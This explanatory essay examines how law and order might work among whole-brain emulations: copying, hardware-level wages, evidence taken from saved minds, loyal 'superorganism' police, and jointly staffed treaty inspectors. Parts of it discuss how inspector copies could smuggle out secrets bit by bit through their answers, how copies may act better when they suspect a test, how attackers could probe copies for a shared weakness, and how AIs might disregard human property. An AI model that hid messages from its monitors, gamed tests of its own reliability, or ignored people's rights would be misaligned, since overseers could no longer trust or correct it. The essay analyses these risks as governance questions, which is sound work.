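# Governance and Law Enforcement in Societies of Emulated or Digital Minds

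## Emulated workers and the problem of keeping order

A whole-brain emulation is a software model of a particular human brain. If the model is good enough, it has that person's memories and habits, behaves as they would, and can do the same job, through a robot body or at a virtual desk. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) shortened the word to "em" and used standard economics and social science to try to work out how a society made up mostly of such workers would live. Ems are one kind of digital mind, a term that covers any mind that runs as software, including an artificial intelligence built some other way. Most writing on crime and law among digital minds concerns ems, because they would have human motives, which are familiar to economists and lawyers.

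Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. They contrast this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, the language model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it has none. This difference would matter greatly to a court that wanted to question a copy of a witness.

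Nobody is close to emulating a human. Zanichelli and colleagues report complete synapse-level wiring maps only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly, with mouse and human work still at the proof-of-concept stage. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) estimates that one human emulation running in real time would need 10,000 to 40,000 standard data-centre chips of the H100 class.

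Hanson assumed that ems would arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability. The 2026 assessment expects the opposite order, and AI's progress since then has made Hanson's order look even less likely. This weakens the em scenario as a forecast, but most of its legal questions also apply to any worker that runs as software and can be copied cheaply.

### What software changes for the law

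An em can be copied onto a blank computer. The two ems have the same memories at the moment of copying, then diverge as their experiences differ. Hanson calls all the copies descended from one original person a clan, and expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans. Many clan members would be spurs, copies made for a short task and then ended or retired. He thinks spurs would do most of the work, often in jobs of about an hour. Law that assumes one body per person is hard to apply to ems. In *If Uploads Come First*, an early essay on the same scenario, Hanson (1994) asked which copies should be held responsible for a crime that one of them commits.

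A saved state is a snapshot of a mind from which someone can later start identical copies. In Hanson's scenario, an em can save one every five subjective minutes, so a killer who misses the archive destroys only some hardware and a few minutes of memory. Hanson also expects ems to regard the end of a spur, a short-lived copy, as a stretch of life they choose not to remember. Plenty of people would disagree, but Scott Alexander points out in his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em* that those who agree will volunteer for short-lived copying, and the economy will fill up with them. An ended spur can't testify, and an investigator can't tell from outside whether it was ended as ordinary business or to destroy evidence.

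The cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, probably over a range from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson takes as typical, an em can spend a subjective year plotting in less than nine hours of calendar time, and police who want to keep up have to rent fast hardware too.

Anyone with access to the machine running an em can also inspect its mind, and Hanson suggests that ems could read one another's thoughts at a surface level by putting matching brain areas into matching states. But an investigator could have a complete record of a suspect's brain without understanding most of it. In the 1994 essay, Hanson compares making an upload, his earlier word for an em, to moving a program onto a new machine, which an engineer can do without knowing how the program works.

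Every em also runs on a computer that may well belong to someone else. In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, Holden Karnofsky sketches a fairly hopeful scenario in which regulators give digital people full legal rights from the start, and each begins with a prepaid hosting contract lasting decades. The server's owner may not make significant changes to their surroundings without consent, and must stop running anyone who asks to be stopped. The owner would still be physically able to break these rules.

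### Why wages fall to the cost of hardware

Hanson's economic argument starts with an em contract lawyer who does not care whether more people like her exist. If someone offers to pay for a copy of her, she agrees as long as she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends largely on whether its wage would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, she does not need a donor, because a lender can pay for the new computer and the copy can repay the loan from its earnings. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until the wage has dropped to her minimum.

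Most ems could refuse to take part and it would make little difference, because copies of a few willing ones could fill a trade. The effective minimum for pay would be the lowest amount that any capable em would accept, and lenders would look for the ems who would accept it. However little an em would accept, its pay would still have to cover the cost of running the copy.

In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson gave the resulting wage as a sum:

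wage = hardware rental + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job

A hypothetical example shows how far wages could fall. Suppose clients spend a fixed $50 million a year on contract lawyers, and 1,000 human lawyers earn $50,000 each. Running one em costs $100 a year, a figure taken from a similar illustration on Slate Star Codex. Training the first em lawyer costs $1 million, which investors want back within the year. This example leaves out the last term of the sum. The first copy costs $100 to run and earns nearly $50,000, so more copies follow, and the human lawyers leave the trade. Copying stops at about 490,000 em lawyers earning roughly $102 each, of which $100 pays for hardware and $2 goes towards the training.

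Hanson's own estimate is looser. He expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the hardware cost, or at most about $400 in the example, once about a thousand scanned people compete for jobs and a thousand useful tweaks to their minds are available. He stresses that such workers need not go hungry or fall ill, since comfort in virtual reality costs little. But they would spend their whole income on staying switched on, so a court could take almost nothing from them and a $1,000 fine would mean little.

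In a passage of the book that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another. If the lawyers in the earlier example all belonged to one clan, and the clan agreed to stop at 1,000 copies, clients would still pay $50 million, but the hardware would cost $100,000 instead of $49 million. After training costs, the clan would keep $48.9 million a year. Low wages therefore require either enough rival clans to make such a pact unworkable or an authority that can break it up.

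Governments could try to stop wages from falling by capping the number of copies or setting a minimum wage. Hanson accepts that strong global regulation of copying could work, but it would take intense surveillance, which he thinks would be hard to manage. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, which makes a related argument about AI workers, allows that technical progress could also hold wages up for a while by making labour more productive, until scarce land and energy set the limit. The fall in wages would not begin while running one em still took tens of thousands of chips.

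### What there would be to police

Theft of minds is the offence with no close precedent. A thief who takes the lawyer's saved state gets a million dollars' worth of training and can start copies on any private machine. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates might secretly make millions of copies from a single stolen one and use torture to force them all to work. In more ordinary cases of unlicensed copying, an employer might run more copies than the contract allows, or an em might copy itself in defiance of a legal cap.

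Someone who steals a copy of an em could enslave or abuse it inside a private computer, though either could also happen without theft. By 2016 Hanson was arguing that low wages remove most of the profit from slavery. In his example, an enslaved lawyer earns its master $2 a year more than it costs to run. This seems right for routine labour in a settled market, but it fails for the period before wages fall, when the same stolen copy would earn a profit of almost $50,000. It also does not apply to captors who want secrets or enjoy cruelty. Abuse would be hard to prove, since torturing an em leaves no direct physical trace.

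How much such abuse matters morally depends on whether ems feel anything. Karnofsky believes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would be as conscious as the person. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, say more cautiously that some digital minds might be sentient or have some other claim to moral status.

Seizing hardware would combine several crimes that human law treats separately. Someone who took a data centre by force would take the building, the businesses inside it and the emulated people, and could then pause those people or put them to work.

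Clans and firms would commit the commercial offences. The lawyers' pact is price-fixing, which would be unusually easy to arrange among copies who think alike and trust one another. Hanson expected some copy families to decide centrally how many copies to make, in order to control prices. There would also be more opportunities for fraud than there are now. A firm could promise a spur a long retirement and delete it instead, or lie to workers about where they are, since they couldn't tell a good simulation from the real office. *Rules*, the chapter on law in *The Age of Em*, gives another reason to expect more of this. Fiercer competition rewards honest success, but where enforcement is weak it also rewards cheating that passes for success.

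The last problem is rebellion, which Hanson played down. He wrote that uploads might refuse to repay their loans and seize capital by force, but that short people could in principle rise up against tall people too, and never do. They have tall friends, and they would have to wonder which group would be attacked next. He advised integrating uploads into ordinary society and not treating them as property. His comparison is weaker than his advice, because short people have no particular means of acting together, while a million copies of one person may be very good at it. *Rules* concedes that clans may form effective coalitions even better than families do.

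### Four costs of enforcement

A society spends money on enforcement to detect offences, prove them, punish them and keep the enforcers honest. The cost also includes lost output, such as the hours a firm spends on audits or the work a convicted em does not do.

A technology that helps with one part of law enforcement can easily make another part harder. Hanson thought ems would be wary of travelling as data without encryption, because it protects minds in transit from thieves, but he also expected it to hide covert copying from governments. Similarly, an archived state from just before a crime could show what the accused knew and intended, making the crime easier to prove, but every archive must also be guarded against theft.

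*Rules* proposes a police spur that searches someone's private files and then ends itself if it finds no violation, so that outsiders learn only that the search found nothing. This makes detection cheaper, because people have less reason to resist a search that leaks nothing. Somebody must still keep the enforcers honest by confirming that the spur really ended, that nobody altered it beforehand and that it reported truthfully. Wages of $102 a year make inspectors cheap to hire, but they also leave suspects unable to pay fines, which pushes the state towards more expensive punishments.

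The claim that enforcement is cheap is therefore four claims, any of which could be false even if the other three are true. Writers have given three broad answers to how order would be kept. Hanson expects ordinary law to continue and to become easier to apply in several respects. Carl Shulman (2010) described superorganisms, groups of related copies ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. On this view, tested loyalty would replace much of the work of courts and police. The third answer is that whoever controls the computers would rule. Karnofsky warns of a world where a server's owner could run anything on it. Caplan objected at Econlib (2016) that employers would mostly copy humble, uncomplaining workaholics, which suggests that few emulated workers would resist.

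## The view that ordinary law would work, and work cheaply

Hanson expects ems to keep order much as people do now, with courts, contracts and private property. He sees no reason for law to disappear, because ems would have human minds and quarrels, and law has served most farming and industrial societies. In his summary of the chapter on law, he makes only the modest general claim that law becomes easier for ems "in some ways".

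Most of those ways concern evidence. A human court has to work out what somebody knew or intended from what they said and did, often years later. An em court could sometimes inspect the em's mind directly, or run a copy of the em and question it.

### Evidence from minds and copies

Suppose the em contract lawyer from the earlier example sells a client a contract with a flaw that ruins the client. If she knew about the flaw, she committed fraud and should face a much higher penalty than if she had carelessly missed it.

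In *Rules*, Hanson suggests that even shallow mind reading could help a court judge pain, intent and lies. It suits pain best, because the reader can feel the pain while it lasts. It could also help detect lies, since the reader can compare a defendant's testimony with her thoughts as she gives it. Intent is harder to judge, because she would have formed it well before the trial, if she formed it at all. Mind reading works by matching one brain's state to another's, so the people best able to read a defendant would presumably be her own copies, who have the most reason to protect her.

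Saved states are better for answering questions about the past. If ems save every few minutes, the court could take a state from just before the lawyer sent the contract, start a copy from it and ask the copy about the hole. The copy would not remember sending the contract, and later events could not have distorted its memory. It could still lie, and a competent lawyer would guess why she was being questioned, so the court would probably want a mind reader there as well.

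This would be good evidence of what she knew but weaker evidence of what she intended, since she might have made up her mind after the save. A court could also put the copy into a simulation of that afternoon to see what it does. Hanson expects ems to agree to occasional simulations that they can't tell from reality, but he also expects ems in unusual situations to suspect a simulation and behave especially well. Even if a hundred copies went through the afternoon and eighty of them sent the contract, the court would mainly have learned what sort of person she is. Both methods also require an archive, and a lawyer who plans a fraud can skip a save or wipe one. A law that made everybody keep their archives would need inspectors to enforce it.

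Hanson also suggests split tests on spurs, which can reveal biases that a person may not know they have, though only those that somebody thinks to test for. Two copies of a judge start from the same state and read the same case file, except that in one file the defendant belongs to a different clan. Researchers who study bias in human judges have to compare different judges or different cases, because a judge who has read a file can't come to it fresh again. With copies, the changed detail is the only difference apart from chance. To rule out chance, a court would want many pairs. A hundred pairs working for an hour each would cost about $2.30 in hardware at the earlier price of $100 a year. If 60 of the hundred copies given one version convicted and only 45 of those given the other did, the judge is probably biased.

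Copies could also help establish the wishes of the dead. An em who has retired or been archived can state its own wishes. If nothing remains of the em itself, Hanson would ask a very close copy. This is better evidence than most probate courts get, but the close copy may also be the heir, and it has had different experiences from the original since the two split.

Hanson describes a "safe" for settling disputes about secrets. Each side puts in a spur, the two spurs talk freely, and only a yes or no comes out. A client who suspected the lawyer of reusing its confidential terms could send in a spur to look through her files, and would learn only whether the suspicion was right. Both sides would have to trust whoever built the safe.

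Hanson thinks more efficient em law might also rely less on prison and more on unusual devices, such as prediction markets on court outcomes and gambled lawsuits. In a gambled lawsuit, the parties to a small claim enter it in a lottery, and the few claims that win go to trial for a proportionally larger sum. If a trial costs $100, nobody will sue over $10. If one such claim in a hundred goes to trial for $1,000, the average legal cost falls to $1 a claim. But an em who earns $102 a year can't pay $1,000, so this works only if a clan or an insurer will pay on the defendant's behalf.

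### Terms agreed before a copy exists

Better evidence helps with disputes that reach a court, and Hanson relies on property, contract and trade to prevent most others. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post answering Shulman's paper on loyal groups of copies, he argues that these institutions already let strangers work together without sharing many values. His precedent is farming. For centuries, individual farmers faced starvation if their land did not yield enough food, and they often lost out to others who used their resources better. The system was harsh, but it put land to use without requiring farmers to be devoted to one another.

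Ems would have an advantage over farmers because they could agree to the terms of a life before it began. The lawyer might decide that her next copy will start with a certain sum and a certain debt, run for as long as it can pay for its hardware, and then end. After the copying, both ems would remember making that decision. No human has ever consented to the conditions of their own birth, so the usual complaint against harsh contracts, that one side had no choice, would be harder to make against these. Hanson accepts that such a system would favour people who take these deals peacefully, but he thinks it would need much less selection than a society of copies loyal enough to die for the group.

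A copy that remembers a promise may still break it. When its money runs out, it may hide, steal or plead for more time, and somebody then has to switch it off. In 1994 Hanson proposed using access to credit to put pressure on copies before that point. Lenders could refuse anyone whose fellow copy had deliberately defaulted, or lend to a whole family of copies at once, so that every member had a reason to keep the others honest. Lenders would then need the courts less often, but the family would have to monitor its members and do some of the enforcement itself.

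The agreement also covers only copies that the original chose to make. A copy that a thief starts from a stolen state has not agreed to anything, and dealing with it requires a police force that can find it.

### Why ems might leave human property alone

Ordinary humans would be the hardest case for this system because they would own a great deal, at least at first, but be slow, outnumbered and mostly unemployable. In *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 post, Hanson compares their position to that of someone choosing a foreign country to retire to. A sensible retiree would look for friends, low prices and safety from theft, and pay little attention to what the locals tell pollsters about their values. He argues that humans should judge robots far more capable than themselves the same way. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans, human savings should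 be fairly safe.

In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson observes that people today do not kill retirees and take their belongings, partly because they have ties to them and partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on. Ems might not kill or rob humans, for the same reasons, if they used the same or closely connected institutions and kept many social ties to humans. Ems do not expect to become human, but many expect to retire, and would then be vulnerable in much the same way. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson proposes to strengthen this restraint by enforcing retirement and bequest contracts so consistently that later generations would be afraid to break them, in case the rest of contract law broke down.

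Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* (2026) uses the example of Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because every other owner in America would then wonder who was next. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that humans and AIs gain from many small trades and have more to lose by fighting. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi said that their proposal needs AIs that want to hire humans, whereas his would protect humans who live entirely on their investments. Hanson's retirees live this way.

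Katja Grace tested Hanson's argument in *Might law save us from uncaring AI* by asking which of the forces that keep law stable depend on human nature. Two of these forces seem not to. Anyone organising a majority to rob a minority has to approach many people, any of whom might report the plot. And if the plot succeeds, it shows that such plots work, so members of the majority have to worry about being the next victims. Compassion and conformity also help keep law stable, and those may be peculiar to humans. Ems would have both, which favours the em scenario.

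Grace's main worry is that an obvious line might divide the victims from everyone else, so that the majority could see where the robbery would stop and need not fear being next. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares press this objection in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer will rob the neighbours. They argue that advanced AIs could respect one another's property while ignoring humans', and could check one another's honesty by inspecting minds instead of relying on reputation.

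The hen comparison is strong for alien minds but weaker for ems, who remember being human and may have human relatives. The clearest division in an em society might also be between fast and slow minds rather than between ems and humans. Retired ems would then be grouped with humans, and every worker who hoped to retire would have some reason to defend the slow. According to an abstract for a law talk at the University of Oxford, rules help people get around bias, limited memory and the difficulty of coordinating in large numbers, so agents without those limits have less reason to value the rule of law. Ems would keep most of those limits, which is another reason to treat them separately from alien minds.

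Caplan objects that ems would live through millennia in one human year, so even a 0.5% chance that each em generation seizes human property adds up to a risk of around 40% a year. That figure requires about a hundred generations a year. If ems ran at a thousand times human speed, with a new generation every 25 subjective years, there would be 40 generations a year and the annual risk would be 18%, which is still terrible for anyone who hopes to live on their savings for decades. However, Caplan chose the 0.5% for illustration, and his calculation assumes the risk is the same for every generation, when a custom that has held for a thousand subjective years might be safer than a new one. Hanson replied that "a reasonable hope" is not a guarantee.

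Even if ems never openly confiscated anything, humans could lose their wealth legally. Grace notes that it isn't hard to steal from minorities under the guise of justice, and a commenter on Hanson's reply to Chalmers noted that hyperinflation would wipe out old savings. Assadi's own history includes a case in which the state was too weak to keep its word. He attributes the removal of the Cherokees from their treaty lands partly to racist ideology and partly to a lack of police to keep settlers out. Breaking those treaties gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers, but by then the Cherokees had lost the land. Shared institutions therefore seem to protect fairly well against sudden confiscation, as long as power is spread among many groups, but poorly against slow losses that never frighten other owners.

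### The extra cost and the whole cost

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson says that property, contract and trade could "cheaply" achieve most of the coordination that Shulman wanted from shared values. He goes on to defend a narrower claim, that once a property system exists, applying it within a set of copies adds a cost that seems small next to the likely cost of giving those copies strongly shared values. This does not show that em law itself would be cheap.

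The difference is clearer in symbols. Let F be the cost of protecting property among strangers, m the extra cost of applying the same rules among the copies in one clan, and V the cost of making those copies so loyal that they need no rules between themselves. Hanson points out that loyal copies would still need protection from theft and enslavement by other clans, so both arrangements have to pay F:

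cost with law throughout = F + m

cost with loyal clans = F + V

He argues that m is much smaller than V, and he may well be right. But F is the same in both lines, so comparing them doesn't show how large F is. Suppose F is $10 million a year for the $50 million trade in contract law, m is $200,000 and V is $3 million. Law is then clearly the better choice, but it still takes more than a fifth of the trade's income.

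Hanson accepts that some enforcement could be expensive. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, the Gizmodo interview that supplied the wage formula, he warned that a minimum wage for ems might need "draconian" enforcement. The further the legal wage rose above the market wage, the more employers would gain by running hidden copies. He also said he assumes little regulation because such scenarios are easier to analyse. That assumption lowers the expected cost of enforcement, because a state with few rules has few offences to police. Limits on copying or wage guarantees would cost much more to enforce.

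His warning that fierce competition rewards cheats where enforcement is weak is a reason to expect F to be large even with few rules. In the lawyer example, an honest firm has to charge at least $102 a year for each worker, including $2 to repay the training. A rival that runs stolen copies doesn't have to repay the training, so it can charge $101 and take the customers. In a trade with comfortable margins, a 2% saving from cheating might be only a nuisance to honest firms. Here the honest firm can't absorb the difference, so it has to cheat too or close unless somebody stops the rival.

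Hanson concludes that ems should be all the more eager to choose laws that stop cheats from prospering. Competition between cities would help when the harm falls within the city that allows it, because clients and lenders would avoid a city whose courts failed to protect them. It would do much less about a city that shelters firms running copies stolen elsewhere, since that city would collect the profits while others bore the losses. Competition therefore makes good enforcement valuable, but it also increases how much enforcement a society needs and could reward places that refuse to provide it.

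### What would have to be true

Detection is cheap only if offences happen where somebody can see them. Hanson counts on wider surveillance, operating systems that protect property, and tiny identification tags attached to physical goods. These would help a lot in an office or a public data centre, but they would do little to detect a stolen copy of an emulated lawyer running on an unregistered private machine.

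Archives make crimes cheaper to prove only if genuine ones survive from the right moment and a court can force people to open them. A suspect who controls the only archive can destroy it. If a neutral company holds it instead, someone has to pay and guard that company, and the court has to be able to tell an altered state from an original.

Punishment requires somebody who can pay. Some older legal systems sold offenders who had no money into slavery, and some held their families liable as well, as discussed on Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast that Hanson hosts with the philosopher Agnes Callard. Hanson expects clans to take on the family's role. If a clan could disown any copy that got into trouble, the court would be left with an em that spends its whole income on hardware and has nothing left to pay with.

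Somebody also has to run the system without abusing it. Hanson worries that clan coalitions could distort legal decisions, and his property system needs an enforcer they can't control. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading-group discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant proposed giving each family of copies a single vote and joint responsibility for its members' crimes, with a central power to keep the peace between families. Another replied that any legal system is feasible if one assumes a monopoly on force that can impose it.

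Finally, the law must not delay work much. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes an economy that doubles every month, a growth rate Caplan finds absurd. If investments grew at the same rate, a defendant who kept a disputed $1,000 through a year-long lawsuit would turn it into about $4.1 million, so courts would have to award interest at that rate or decide very quickly. Fast ems could argue even a long case within a day, but a human plaintiff would need someone faster to handle it.

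## The view that loyal copies would replace ordinary law

Courts and contracts help people who want different things and do not fully trust one another. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that the members of a superorganism, who would accept deletion for the sake of shared aims, would have little need for either among themselves. He predicted that superorganisms would come to dominate an unregulated em economy, and he described what a government could do with such staff. The claim about government could be right even if the economic prediction is wrong, because a government needs only a few suitable minds to copy.

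### Copies that accept deletion

Like a person, an em would tire, get distracted, grow bored and need sleep, so its output would vary over the day. Shulman proposes saving an em regularly, finding the state in which it worked best, and starting a copy of that state whenever a short job comes in. When the copy finishes, its employer deletes it and runs another fresh copy on the same computer. He thinks this might raise output severalfold on jobs that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, the em contract lawyer could spend an afternoon reading a client's papers and save a new state, and copies of that state could then draft one clause each. A lawyer who cared mainly about her own survival would try to escape at the end of the hour, but a member of a superorganism would accept replacement.

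Experiments could bring larger gains, because each improvement builds on the last. A clan could train thousands or millions of copies of the lawyer in different ways, keep the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Most such changes would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, so trying them would be practical only if the clan could delete the failures. Some improvements would work only on the mind the clan had experimented on, so rivals could not use them.

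Some people might agree to be deleted because they believe they would survive through their copies. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed, or leaned towards believing, that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. As Shulman notes, the question concerned a person's successor, but a deleted lawyer may leave only siblings, copies that branched off before her last hour of work. Others might regard deletion as death and accept it anyway, as some soldiers are willing to die for their country.

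The gain in output requires only that copies accept deletion, and they could do that without being loyal to anyone. Many of Hanson's ems would accept it, because they think of a spur's end as forgetting an hour. A commenter on *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson's reply to the paper, pointed out that ems who all put the individual first share a value, but that sharing it won't make them a superorganism. Loyalty therefore needs a separate explanation. Part of Shulman's explanation is that an em who is about to split into two copies, and cares equally about both, will want each to care about the other as much as about itself. This gives her a reason to train herself to care that way before she splits.

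Hanson's main objection to relying on brief copies of one central em is that different jobs require different skills. Copies adapt to the work they do, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. The em that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist, and Hanson expects innovation to suffer. A clan could keep separate saved states for tax law and for litigation, but it would have to keep both loyal as they grew apart. The lack of specialists is a serious problem for a firm that has to beat its rivals at every job, but less serious for a police department, which can tolerate a mediocre detective if she is honest.

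### Testing loyalty and keeping it fixed

Employers today judge loyalty from references and past conduct. Employers of ems could also test a saved state directly. Shulman lists exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and observation of the emulation software. Since all copies of a state start out identical, testing one tells the employer something about the rest.

Suppose a police department runs 3,000 copies of a candidate, offers each a bribe in a different staged setting, and all of them refuse. By a standard statistical rule, the department can be 95% confident that the candidate would accept fewer than one in a thousand bribes of that kind. Human recruitment has no comparable test. But if the department deploys a million copies and criminals offer each of them one bribe, the result is still consistent with up to a thousand corrupt officers. It also covers only the kinds of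 bribe the testers thought of, and a candidate who suspects a test may behave better than usual.

The test shows what the candidate was like when saved, but a copy's later experiences may change what it cares about. Shulman proposes deleting each copy after a limited time and starting a new one from the same saved state. An officer who was slowly coming to sympathise with a smuggler, for example, would be replaced by a copy that had never met him.

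Hanson doubts that values are so easy to keep fixed. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he suspects that Shulman pictures them as a small file that takes up almost no space in a large mind. If values are tangled up with the rest of a mind, they may shift whenever the mind adapts to local conditions, and finding and correcting the shifts could take a lot of work. Regular resets avoid much of this work for routine tasks, since nobody has to look for drift in a copy that is about to end, but not for tasks that depend on memory. A detective three months into a fraud case can't be reset to her first morning without losing her progress on the case. Her department could save a new state that includes what she has learned, but it would also include any change in her loyalties, so someone would have to test it again. She could leave notes for a fresh copy instead, but if she had been bribed, she could use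 them to mislead her successor.

The effort needed to detect drift therefore affects policing as well as business. It would be small for guards and patrols and much greater for detectives, diplomats and senior officials, who have the most power to do harm.

Hanson also argues that minds with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. Ten thousand officers who all want to catch the same thief still have to decide who searches where and whose report to believe. Any police force has this management problem, and Hanson concedes that copies of one intensely trained worker would find it somewhat easier to coordinate, but he denies that this would lead to much more unity on larger scales. A patrol force is close to the case where he grants the advantage, because many copies do similar work. His doubt applies more strongly to a whole government, which has to combine many kinds of work.

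### Why competition might favour superorganisms

Where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a small advantage in output can decide who survives. In the earlier example, an em lawyer costs $102 a year, of which $100 pays for hardware. Suppose a superorganism's lawyers cost the same but do 10% more work. The superorganism then breaks even charging about $93 for a year of an independent lawyer's work. The independent lawyer can't pay for her hardware at that price, so she has to find a subsidy or stop running. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could easily become most of the em population.

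Loyal copies could also profit from their own improvements without help from a court. A clan that spends heavily on developing a better lawyer has to limit the number of copies, or wages will fall to the cost of hardware before it recovers the money. An ordinary firm would rely on patents and copyright, which pirates would have a strong incentive to ignore. In a superorganism, no member would want to make unauthorised copies, because all of them would want the group to recover its costs. Their shared aims would also prevent most disputes over pay, ownership and which copies to shut down next.

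Hanson argues that even loyal clans would need property rights against one another, because outsiders could still steal a saved state. This objection does not refute Shulman's account of life inside a superorganism, but it limits how far loyalty could replace law.

*Shulman On Superorgs* also offers evidence from history. In evolution and in human organisations, the winners often enforce strong loyalty within small units, such as a single brain or a team, and much less across a species or a nation. Hanson infers that cheap copying might make loyal groups somewhat larger, but not large enough to cover a civilisation. He adds that evolution and culture have already fitted human minds for loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. In the lawyer example, a 10% advantage disappears if loyalty training makes each copy 10% slower.

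These are good reasons to doubt that superorganisms would take over the economy, although the historical pattern comes from creatures and firms that could not make exact copies of a trained member. The reasons matter much less to a government, which can pay for slower officers out of taxes. Shulman argues that a country without superorganisms might fall behind countries that had them, but a state could want loyal police even if no firm found loyal lawyers worth the cost.

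### A police force from one saved state

A government's power depends heavily on whether its staff do what it asks. Police take bribes, clerks ignore instructions and soldiers refuse to fire on crowds. Shulman suggests that a government could fill its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies of trusted saved states, and replace each copy after a short period of work. It might have one copy to watch each of the other residents, although the hardware for these copies could then cost as much as the hardware for everyone they watched.

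A state with this capacity could try to enforce rules that most governments could not. Shulman mentions bans on weapons of mass destruction and limits on copying and on experiments with ems. Even the minimum wage that Hanson thought would need draconian enforcement might be practical with a loyal officer in every workplace.

The officers would serve a bad cause just as reliably. Shulman writes that such a force could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he attributed the collapse of the Soviet Union to Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev rose to the top of the system while thinking much of it was terrible, and he would not use violence to hold it together. Officers restarted every week from the same loyal state would have no chance to develop such doubts. Forethought's *The trajectory of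 the future could soon get set in stone* describes a similar arrangement for an artificial intelligence whose goal is to enforce a constitution. Its makers would store copies in several places, so that no one could easily destroy them all, and later reload the original as a check.

A democracy would therefore want officers who could disobey. On 80,000 Hours, Shulman said that automated police and soldiers should refuse illegal orders and also resist illegal attempts to reprogram them, since a plotter could otherwise remove the refusal. But it is hard to decide what counts as illegal when a president, a congress and a supreme court all disagree. In several such crises in Latin America, the army picked a side. A human army might split, but copies facing the same facts would probably all choose the same side, so whoever selected the saved state would have made that choice in advance, perhaps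 without realising it. Shulman wants rival factions to examine jointly how such minds would behave in many possible crises, and a large supermajority to approve the minds' motives before anyone relies on them.

Identical officers would also share weaknesses. Bostrom and Shulman warn that attackers could experiment on exact copies to find a psychological vulnerability, then use it against an entire clan. A thief with one officer's saved state could try ten thousand lies on private copies until one worked, then tell it to every officer in the city at once. Resetting the officers would not help, because a fresh copy would believe the lie again unless somebody had warned her. A state could protect itself by recruiting from many unrelated people, whose weaknesses would differ, but it would then have to test each of them and get them to work together.

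### Joint inspection between rivals

Hanson's point about property rules between groups applies most strongly to relations between states, which have no shared loyalty to fall back on. Fear of retaliation might not keep the peace either. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other with a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. Self-interested inhabitants would each face a 90% chance of death, whereas a superorganism could treat the losses as ordinary deletions and make new copies on hardware built with the spoils of war. Two such powers would have good reason to want a disarmament treaty, but neither could easily trust the other to keep it.

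Shulman proposes that both sides staff the inspections. Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, agree to ban a weapon. Each contributes copies of an em it already trusts, and mixed teams observe and test everyone in both countries for violations. Each team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering, and all the members can check the sensory feeds together. If the Southland member sees a banned weapon, she can alert the outside world through her own channel without her Northland colleague's agreement.

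Northland would worry that she was a spy. Shulman would allow the teams to send only short, public messages, which leave little room for codes. He would also regularly return the inspectors to their saved states, so that an inspector would forget a Northland missile base before she could describe it at home. Some information could still get out. A yes-or-no report carries one bit, so 256 reports could spell out a typical encryption key if the inspector were free to choose her answers. But every false "yes" would be a public accusation, and Northland could ask for an investigation.

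Resets also make it harder for inspectors to keep up with new technology. An inspector saved in March may not recognise a weapon invented in June. If Southland teaches her about it and saves her again, Northland has to decide whether the new version is safe to admit. Hanson's objection about adaptation therefore applies to treaty enforcement too, especially in a fast-changing em economy.

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law, describes the same conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets. It proposes that states use AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. An agent that won't build a weapon banned by the treaty reduces the need for laboratory inspections, but the other parties to the treaty would still want proof that every relevant agent had this restriction.

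Shulman thinks more and more superorganisms could join such a scheme until it produced a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. He expects ems to want a singleton if they could get one, because uncontrolled competition might force them to adopt risky changes to their own minds. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2006) describes another way to reach one, through a moral code whose followers are required to favour one another. Once enough agents had adopted the code, the rest might join out of self-interest. The agents would need a workable way to monitor one another, but not a common ancestor.

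### Treaty bots and hidden flaws

A treaty bot would replace the mixed team with a single digital mind that both sides trusted to enforce the agreement. Bostrom and Shulman think it would often need at least human-level intelligence, because it would be useful mainly for enforcing terms that call for judgment. It might, for example, enforce a promise not to prepare for war, which conventional inspectors could not verify just by counting missiles.

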